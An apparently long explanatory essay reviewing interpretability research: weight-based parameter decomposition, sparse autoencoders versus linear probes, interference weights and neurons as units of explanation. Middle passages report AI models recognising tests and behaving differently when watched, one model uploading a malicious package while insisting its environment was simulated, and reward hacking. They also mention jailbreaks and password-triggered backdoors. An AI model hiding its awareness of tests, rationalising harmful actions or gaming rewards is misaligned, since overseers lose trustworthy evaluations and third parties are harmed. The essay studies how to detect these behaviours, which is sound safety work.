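The usual way to change one behaviour is to train for it. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. Bushnaq and colleagues trained adapters for the same matrix on either 10 or 947 examples. Each example was a token on which subcomponent 2359 mattered, with the 20 tokens before and after it. Training rewarded predicting "o" at the right place and penalised changes to the predictions on the surrounding tokens.

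With 10 examples, the adapters had smaller side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens, but not across the dataset. That makes sense, because the penalty covered only about 400 surrounding tokens and training used no data about side effects elsewhere. With 947 examples, or about 38,000 surrounding tokens, the adapters had smaller side effects on both measures.

The edit works, but ordinary training works better when there are enough examples. In this experiment, the researchers used the VPD subcomponent to choose the examples. That hardly matters for emoticons, because anyone could collect a thousand of them. But when people can't easily label a behaviour, a subcomponent that picks out the right tokens could be valuable even if an adapter then did the editing. Bushnaq and colleagues see promise in such cases, and in cases where someone wants to understand the edit itself.

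They call the experiment very preliminary and the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted only to them, and they used the first interpretable editing technique they tried. A writing direction that avoided disturbing layer 3 might narrow the gap with the adapters.

### What a successful edit says about the mechanism

The edit is good evidence that the subcomponent's reading direction distinguishes a colon that starts an emoticon from other colons well enough to control a prediction. But the edit discards the writing direction, so it doesn't test what the subcomponent originally did with that information.

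A direction found in activations might have worked just as well for this edit. Suppose someone trained a classifier on the same layer's activations to recognise the start of an emoticon, and it learned a direction p. Adding the unit vector for "o" times pᵀ to the weights would be the same kind of edit, but its success would not show that the classifier had found one of the network's own mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their edit with adapters but not with an edit like this one. That comparison would have been a more informative test of the parameters-first view.

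The measure of success also depends on the subcomponent. It is the probability of "o" averaged over tokens where number 2359 is active, although five other subcomponents respond to emoticons. If the edited model still completed an emoticon as ":)" where number 2359 was inactive, the score wouldn't show it. If the model changed that emoticon to ":o", as intended, the change could count as a side effect.

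We learn more about a subcomponent's original job by removing it. After "The princess lost", for example, removing one attention output subcomponent in layer 3 changes the model's top prediction from "her" to "his". The equivalent test for emoticons would be to remove all six subcomponents and check whether the model gets worse only at completing emoticons. To find out whether this works in general, researchers could pick subcomponents at random, predict the effect of removing each one, and count how often the predictions are right.

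### Judging a tool by what it can do

Many people who work with activations want to detect a dangerous request or find out why a model misbehaved, and they don't need to identify the network's own parts to do so. They judge a method by whether it beats the alternatives. Sparse autoencoders have done poorly by this standard, but simpler activation methods have done well.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction in activation space from labelled examples. The training set had about 4,000 prompts. The main test used different datasets and new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat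 a dangerous question in capital letters.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe limited to one SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, it did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations than on the originals, so the SAE was apparently losing relevant information.

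Smith and colleagues don't know why. The model may not treat harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the SAE is working as intended. Or the model may have the concept and the SAE failed to capture it. The probe works for monitoring in either case. The team put less effort into SAE research after this and similar results elsewhere. They also doubted whether a model has a set of "true concepts", and argued that an approximate understanding could be enough for important goals such as detecting deception.

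Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that SAEs at first looked promising for finding misleading patterns in data and for several other tasks, but simple methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how early gains kept disappearing once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. The emoticon edit followed much the same pattern when compared with the adapters trained on 947 examples.

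DeepMind's interpretability team made this a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The paper recommends choosing a measurable task connected to a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, and developing complicated ones only when those fail. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, and concluded that it had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. It still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

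The essay's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the measured rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple steering. The rate in ordinary use may not be 8%, since the essay says the steering only partly fixed the problem, and it may also have affected other behaviour. But the steering did show that the original 0% was misleading, without any need to decompose the model's weights.

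This standard allows parameter decomposition. The essay supports complex methods, including ambitious reverse-engineering, if they demonstrably work on an important task. But it calls for more justification for research on tiny models, because their quirks may not carry over to large ones. VPD has been tried mainly on tiny models.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against requiring every method to beat alternatives that don't look inside the model, because the field would then keep methods that improve a score and lose those that produce understanding. The DeepMind team partly agrees, and wants some researchers to continue with open-ended basic science. It seems right to treat VPD as basic science for now. Testing it on a four-layer model is a reasonable way to find out whether its decomposition is faithful, but the results don't yet give anyone a reason to use VPD instead of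 a probe.

### Activation tools on frontier models

Laboratories now routinely use activation tools to examine their strongest models. One of the newer tools, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation vector into a written description and the other to reconstruct the vector from that description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must carry much of the information in the vector.

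Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with independent methods. These checks matter because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions.

A more difficult case came in September 2026, when Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. The investigators checked whether its internal state matched what it wrote. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described it as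 simulated. A second tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. It detected signs of words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive and only weakly suggestive, partly because the autoencoders can produce false descriptions. In its answers to later questions, the model wrote an argument that the environment was simulated. Some descriptions of those answers present the model as "building a justification for continuing", but they may just summarise the text.

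The activation tools supported the case for biased reasoning, but the case didn't depend on them, because the stronger evidence came from experiments on behaviour. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of its actions. Further hints that the system was real made the model more likely to admit that it was, but didn't significantly change what the model did.

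Activation tools also need little enough compute for continuous monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Although Goodfire also developed VPD, it used activation probes to detect the hacking in real time.

### Whether a useful reading can mislead

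People who decompose weights reply that a feature without a clear causal role can mislead even a monitor. Suppose a network represents harmful intent in one direction and a closing bracket in another, and in the training data every harmful prompt ends with a bracket and no harmless prompt does. A probe that reads only the bracket direction would get every training example right but miss any harmful prompt without the bracket.

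Something like this nearly happened in the DeepMind experiment. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and differed in formatting, including whether they ended in brackets. Probes could detect these differences, which the researchers found by checking the SAE latents their sparse probes used. After they corrected the data, the ordinary probes worked on unseen jailbreaks. The researchers dealt with the problem using activation tools and a harder test, without knowing which weights compute harmful intent.

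That approach needs examples with known answers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* itself warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception if it catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". Questions like whether Mythos 5 privately believed its target was real have no certain labels. The parameters-first objection is strongest here, because a signal for "real" in the activations doesn't show that the model used it when deciding what to do.

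The same problem affects measurements of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which a judge model scored internal readings from each conversation. In 43% of the conversations, the judge connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the audited model made, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

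Steering can help answer that question. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing test awareness made that model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. This doesn't fully explain how the model uses the information, but it measures an effect on behaviour in a frontier model, which parameter decomposition can't yet do.

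Researchers could compare the two approaches directly on a smaller task, detecting emoticons. Subcomponent 2359's reading, vᵀx, is already a linear probe for emoticons, and VPD found it without labels. Researchers could test it against a probe trained on labelled emoticons, using kinds of text that were not in the data used to produce either one. If directions taken from the weights stayed more accurate on unfamiliar text, people who build monitors would have a practical reason to care whether their features come from weights or activations.

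## Weights that never matter: interference in a one-layer transformer

Activations contain structure that a network never uses, like the circle in the inputs of a network that only adds them. The same is true of weights. When a network squeezes many features into a few dimensions, it ends up with connections between unrelated features. Some of these connections never affect the output, and others make it slightly worse.

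### Three features in a plane

Suppose a network has three features (German text, an open bracket and a mention of cats) and has to return each of them unchanged. Ideally, every feature would have a connection of 1 to itself and 0 to the other two. But the network has only two dimensions in between, so it spaces the three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart. If it computes ReLU(WᵀWx), like the toy model of superposition without its biases, the connections are

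$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\0&0.87&-0.87\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The ideal matrix has rank three, but a matrix that passes through two dimensions has rank at most two. The network must therefore make some wrong connections, such as a weight of −0.5 from German text to open brackets, although the two are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly call such connections interference weights and study them in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025).

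The −0.5 connection between German text and open brackets usually has no effect. If only German text is present, with value 1, the three results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the last two to zero. If the German text also contains an open bracket, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network returns both features at half strength. Setting the connection to zero would fix this and never do any harm, but nobody can change it alone inside the network, because changing W changes the other connections too.

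Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a network's actual weights and the ones it would learn with unlimited capacity. The second is the weights whose removal doesn't increase the loss. The definitions agree about the triangle but not in general, and both take too much computation to apply to every connection in a large model.

They also trained pairs of toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The weights the task required were clearly positive in both networks in each pair, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy network, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them.

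### A transformer rewritten as connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic looked for interference in a trained language model with about 2.9 million parameters. The model has one attention layer with four heads, one MLP with 1,024 neurons, a residual stream with 256 dimensions, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

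The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors. They then multiplied the matrices along each route between two units, where a unit is a token, a position in the text, a latent or an output score. The product for a pair of units is a virtual weight. On the direct route from the token "IN" to the token "utions", for example, it is the dot product of the vector that "IN" adds to the residual stream and the vector used to compute the score for "utions".

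The virtual weights fall into six families, including direct connections from tokens to scores, connections that pass through an attention head, and connections that determine where the heads attend. In total there are 331 million virtual weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters, and they all pass through at most 256 dimensions, which makes this a larger version of the triangle example.

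In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict a final "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it, measured as a KL divergence. For a weight w that leads directly to the score of one token, the estimate is

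$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

where s is the activity of the source, p is the probability the model gives to that token, and the average runs over ordinary text. Suppose the source is active (s = 1) at one position in a thousand. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.00001 then has an effectiveness of about 0.000000045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 has 0.00008, which is about 1,800 times as much. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the network reliably rule out its target. The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

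Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when a weight is removed, so unlike effectiveness, it shows whether the weight makes the predictions better or worse. It takes far more data to estimate than effectiveness, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner, Wu and Batson measured it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens of text.

In this sample, 47.6% of the weights had a positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% had a negative average, though many of these negative averages were too close to zero to be sure of the sign. In total, the helpful weights reduced the loss about 13 times as much as the harmful ones increased it.

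The researchers also removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective:

| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The model's loss was 3.38 nats to begin with, so most of the connections contribute very little. But tens of millions of weights were measurably helpful, which is still too many to read. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take about 8 million virtual weights, or 2.4% of them, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and his co-authors attribute this to the choice of units and suspect that other units would need fewer connections.

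Large weights are sometimes informative. One latent for Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. But another latent fires only on line breaks, mostly in blocks of code, and its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. These weights matter little, because the attention layer sends the latent almost exactly the opposite signal about position. The latent depends mainly on attention to earlier code and on negative weights that keep it off at other whitespace. The researchers had to run text through the model to find this out.

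### Whether parameter components escape the problem

People who decompose weights can point out that these are connections between tokens and transcoder latents. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge that removing one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the model's own parameters. The transcoder is also imperfect, and some of its latents respond to several unrelated things. But those flaws can't explain the "utions" weight, which runs from a token to an output score without passing through the transcoder.

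Parameter components also have virtual weights, because later subcomponents read what earlier ones write, and Turner and his co-authors expect similar interference in them. One motive for decomposing weights was to separate the intended connections from the interference. But as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition does this on a network whose interference is known.

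Olah and colleagues also question whether mechanisms in superposition add up at all. Suppose a network has to double two features but has only one dimension for both. It can represent them as opposite directions and double both with a single weight of 2. A network with more dimensions would use a separate weight of 2 for each feature, and these add up to 4 rather than 2. One can treat the shared weight as a single component, as Braun and colleagues' definition does, because it refers only to the network being analyzed. That answer seems less natural when two features share only some of their weights. Olah and colleagues suspect that the weights then combine more like a maximum than a sum.

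### Decomposing only what some inputs use

The weights alone don't show which connections matter, so every parameter decomposition also needs data. Braun and colleagues tried to use as few components as possible on the network's training distribution, and in SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues counted the components needed for each training example. Which parts of the weights count as components therefore depends on the collection of inputs.

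Antoine Vigouroux and Lee Sharkey use this dependence in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. Their method, targeted parameter decomposition, looks only for the components that a network uses on chosen inputs, called the target data. They put everything else in a weight matrix into one catch-all component, which they don't try to explain.

The method trains on two streams, target text and ordinary text. On target text, an adversary can remove any fraction of the catch-all, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays fully on. The penalty on important subcomponents applies on both streams, but the catch-all is exempt, which pushes any machinery the target text doesn't need out of the subcomponents.

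The second stream is necessary because target text alone doesn't constrain the components enough. If we decompose the toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions using inputs containing only feature 2, the weights for the other four features always receive zero. The components can therefore contain any values there and still reproduce the target outputs perfectly, but removing one of them could have any effect on the other features.

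With both streams, the method worked well on a small network whose input matrix has a separate mechanism for each of 100 inputs. When the target data contained three of these inputs, the method found exactly the three matching mechanisms, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

In the version of the five-feature network with an identity matrix in the middle, the method found different pieces of the same weights depending on the data. With feature 2 as the target, it found one rank-one piece, which returned only that feature's direction. With three features as the target, it found the full rank-two matrix.

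Data can also merge mechanisms. If two subcomponents of a matrix always have readings of 2 and 3 on the target text, one piece that writes 2u₁ + 3u₂ can replace both. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer model from the VPD paper using two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always continue with "np" and "pd". They found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 on the same prompts. Most of the 77 reappeared when they decomposed the model for each prompt separately. Two runs from different random starting points also agreed strongly, and more closely than two full decompositions do.

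For a broader target, they chose CSS, the language that styles web pages. The CSS decomposition took about 7% of the computation of the full one and gave 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. A model built from these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and on English the model mostly predicted "the". One subcomponent responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such specialised subcomponents from the original model damaged its predictions on CSS and left its predictions on other languages unchanged.

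The two researchers then tried to rewire a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. They took two pairs of subcomponents, one for each prompt in a pair, and swapped their writing directions, with some rescaling. The edited model continued "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This is better evidence than the emoticon edit, which introduced a new writing direction, because the swap uses only the original subcomponents' reading and writing directions and training never rewarded it. The task was easy, though, since the model had memorised two short phrases.

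Targeting can also miss subcomponents when a network does the same job twice. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number using two attention layers, either of which was enough. Many of the subcomponents that the method should have found ended up in the catch-all, because the output didn't require them. Vigouroux and Sharkey saw preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Someone who used such a decomposition to erase a fact might remove one copy and leave another. Full decomposition methods also reward small sets of components, so they could have the same problem.

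### How much robustness to demand

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues explain why an adversarial test can be too weak or too strict. If it is too weak, explanations of single inputs may not combine, because the components that explain one input can spoil the output on another.

A completely strict test fails for a different reason. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a theoretical network that has more circuits than neurons but uses only a few circuits on any input. Each idle circuit still adds a small positive or negative error to the output. If n idle circuits each add an error of size ε with a random sign, the total is typically about ε√n, which the network can tolerate. But an adversary can remove the circuits with negative errors and keep the rest, which makes the total about εn/2. That is 50 times the typical total with 10,000 idle circuits, and 500 times with a million.

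The correct decomposition of this network would fail the test. To pass, it would have to count most of the idle circuits as important on every input, so it would no longer explain much. The problem grows with the number of circuits, so it should be worse in larger models.

When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch, because a circuit that leaks upwards on one text may leak downwards on the next. The leaks should therefore mostly cancel out over the batch, while a systematic fault would still show up on many texts.

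This is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't determine how long the adversary should search. Bushnaq and colleagues would base that on the ablations people actually want to perform, so whether a component counts as idle depends partly on what someone plans to do with it. They also concede that the idle circuits in their example are somewhat involved in the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful.

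The compromise also makes it hard to interpret the large errors found when the adversary searches VPD's language model for longer. Some may come from real faults in the decomposition and some from leaks that even a perfect one would have. One way to tell them apart would be to build a network with known circuits in superposition, run the same adversary on its correct decomposition, and use the resulting error as a baseline.

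### Identical weights, different meanings

A more basic objection is that weights have no meaning without inputs. Suppose a classifier in a factory receives two sensor readings and outputs "keep running" if 3x₁ − x₂ is positive and "shut down" otherwise. In one factory, x₁ is the flow of coolant and x₂ is the temperature. In another, the sensors are swapped. The first classifier shuts the machine down when it overheats, and the second keeps it running. Their weights are identical, so any decomposition of the weights alone gives the same result for both and can't show that one of them is dangerous.

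A network's weights reflect its training data only insofar as that helps with the task, and the numbers 3 and −1 don't show which sensor is which. The objection is weaker for a language model, whose vocabulary gives each input and output a fixed label. Turner and his co-authors chose a one-layer model partly for this reason. Even in a language model, a subcomponent deep inside the network has no label until someone examines the texts on which it matters.

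The usual reply, which is correct, is that the parameters-first claim concerns what to decompose and doesn't rule out using data. The objection also applies to activations. Unless we know the input, the vector (4, 4) means as little as the matrix that produced it. Researchers label SAE latents by reading texts that activate them, and the latents an SAE learns depend heavily on its training data. So the objection is a good reason to study inputs, but not to decompose activations instead of weights.

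This reply weakens the original slogan, though. The weights determine what a network does on every possible input, and in that sense they contain its whole functional structure. But mechanisms are defined by how few parts the network needs on each input, and this depends on which inputs occur. The identity matrix had one relevant piece for one set of inputs and two for another. It would be more accurate to say that mechanisms are parts of the weights, identified relative to a particular distribution of inputs.

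Much of the view still holds. The components have to be pieces of the actual network, and researchers can test them on inputs outside the target data, as Vigouroux and Sharkey did when they checked their edits on ordinary text. But the choice of data matters for safety. If a model has a harmful behaviour that only a secret password triggers, and the password never appears in the data, no component will count as important for that behaviour. The weights responsible will still be part of the total, but the method won't be able to separate them from the rest.

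## Individual neurons as the unit of explanation

Every decomposition so far has needed a dataset to determine which parts count as separate. The architecture fixes neurons before training begins, so identifying them takes neither a dataset nor a trained dictionary. Yet both sides of the dispute had ruled neurons out. SAEs began as a way around polysemantic neurons, and Bushnaq's reply to the defenders of SAEs relied on everyone agreeing that neurons had failed.

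In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues accept that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is accurate, but object that it is too long and mixes different functions together. For example, in the network that computes 100 functions on 50 neurons without a shortcut, explaining one function requires describing about six neurons, and each description has to include about eleven irrelevant functions.

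That network has superposition because its designers gave it more functions than neurons. In late 2026, several groups argued that the neurons of real networks are much less tangled.

### A component with a fixed shape

A neuron has a read vector, which is its row in the layer's input matrix, and a write vector, which is its column in the output matrix. In the six-weight network from the beginning, the first neuron reads (3, 1) and writes 2, and the second reads (1, 3) and writes 1. As vectors in parameter space they are

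$$(3,1,0,0,2,0)+(0,0,1,3,0,1)=(3,1,1,3,2,1)$$

so the neurons add up to the whole network, as parameter components must. Each has rank one in each matrix. On the input (1, −1) the second neuron is inactive, so we can remove it.

A neuron is therefore a parameter component whose shape the architecture fixes, and its activation measures how strongly the network uses that component. On (1, 1), both neurons matter, whereas only the sum piece of the first matrix mattered. Neurons automatically satisfy the faithfulness condition, but they don't necessarily give the shortest description.

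Most current language models use gated neurons, which have two read vectors. The activation is

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(r_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(r_{\text{up}}\cdot x)$$

where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU, and the neuron adds a times its write vector w to the residual stream. If the gate reading is 3 and the other reading is 2, a is about 5.7. If the second reading is −2, a is about −5.7 and the neuron writes in the opposite direction. With a gate reading of −3, the gate is nearly closed and a is only about −0.3. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. When the neuron fires strongly, the positive unit reads roughly the sum of the two read vectors and the negative unit reads their difference.

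### The cat and the car

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responds to both cats and cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that cats and cars have nothing relevant in common and the neuron happened to acquire both features.

Nick Cammarata, who helped develop the early research on neurons and now works at Goodfire, rejects this in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

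Cammarata also retracts his interpretation of a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons in the next, and they concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later layers to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. This argument is stronger than the one about the V shape, because almost any two images have some shape in common, whereas we can check the later weights to see whether anything uses the combination. It also applies the parameters-first argument about unused structure to a famous example of superposition.

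His other evidence comes from retraining. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After he made architectural changes of the kind that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated things when they run short of neurons, the smallest versions should have done so the most, but their neurons instead covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

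From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the signed units have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. He argues that much of what looks like a mixture comes from neurons that start with one job and extend it during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. He admits that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the auditor still examines.

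Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to the same news report. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since someone could label every neuron correctly and still not know how they work together.

### Describing a neuron and testing the description

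In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the measurements that go with the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses a router to pick a few experts for each token.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then studied the remaining strong activations by tracing which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Two dissimilar texts can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both, so having one mode doesn't mean that the texts that activate a neuron resemble one another.

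AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron. In a harder test, a model had to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values in the network with these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

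The 2.9% rise in loss may correspond to a larger part of what the model has learned than the percentage suggests. In the small model that VPD decomposed, a rise of that size would undo a substantial part of the training, though the figures for Qwen may be quite different.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects to the 92.2% itself. Qwen3.6 also has a shared expert, which is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all of them compete in one ranking, 12% are enough for the same rise in loss.

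inneratom-ai then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

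These counts are the best current evidence for the complaint that a neuron-by-neuron account is too long. Even if every neuron has a one-line description, nobody can read 286,000 lines to understand one token. The problem is probably smaller for any single prediction, because the limit applies to the loss on all text, and explaining one token may take far fewer neurons.

### What a neuron writes

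*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons write as well as what makes them fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neuron 2760 of layer 28 fires on one prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it raises the score for "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention that name.

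Because a neuron has only one write vector, it can't add one thing for password crackers and an unrelated thing for Gospels, unless it uses opposite signs for the two. That vector could still mix two unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, estimate that this happens in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

That figure is low, but it doesn't limit how many unrelated reasons a neuron can fire for. The John neuron raises the "cat OR car" problem again, because its two jobs share a writing direction. Whether it is one mechanism or two depends on the goal. To explain why the model wrote "John", it may be enough to say that the John neuron fired. But to erase information about password crackers from the model, we would want to remove one job and keep the other, and removing the neuron removes both. VPD's frequency penalty is meant to encourage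 such splits, which the neuron basis doesn't allow.

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons in different layers use the same code. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. If this holds, researchers can compare a neuron in layer 10 with one in layer 20 without translating between layers.

But clean write vectors don't get rid of interference. In the small VPD model, for example, 12,288 neurons write into the same 768-dimensional residual stream.

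The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), applies neurons to safety tasks. Searching neurons' descriptions and outputs yields a detector for harmful text without labelled examples. These detectors generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Used as steering vectors, neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained vectors. Neurons also make it easy to compare a model before and after further training, since each neuron in the new model has a counterpart in the old one. They helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that models had been trained to have.

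### Transcoders that rediscover neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents of 13 transcoders with the neurons of the layers they imitate, and found that many latents were near-copies of a single neuron, with read and write vectors that both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's. In late layers, these copies accounted for more than half of all latent activations in many of the models. Because a transcoder can learn any directions, this is evidence against the view that neurons are poor units.

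They then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting points, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

| Latents in the dictionary | Latents that recur in the second run | Recurring latents that copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about thirty times larger only about doubles the number of stable latents. That number levels off near 20,480, which is the number of neurons in the layer if each neuron is counted once per sign. Much of the extra splitting in large transcoders is therefore not reproducible, and about half of the latents that do recur in the largest dictionary were already present in the weights.

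The copies also account for most of the transcoder's resemblance to the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in the input affect the transcoder's output and the layer's output. The similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the copies alone, but about 0.05 for all the other latents. This is evidence that transcoders match a layer partly through computations the layer doesn't perform.

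The other latents may still be useful. When Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, the best latent activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. Gemma used three polysemantic neurons to translate the Russian word for "red", while the transcoder had a clean latent for "red" that combined two to four neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at their strongest activations, but clearly harder over their full range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons strongly associated with one concept respond to several, often at different levels of activation. A description based on the strongest activations could easily miss the other concepts.

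### Jobs that several neurons share

A single neuron is rarely enough for a whole task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose "are" after "the parents" and "is" after "the parent". They kept a chosen set of neurons, fixed the rest at their average values, and checked whether the preference for the right verb survived. They also fixed the chosen set instead and checked whether the preference disappeared. A set of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, which made the circuit as sparse as one built from SAE latents.

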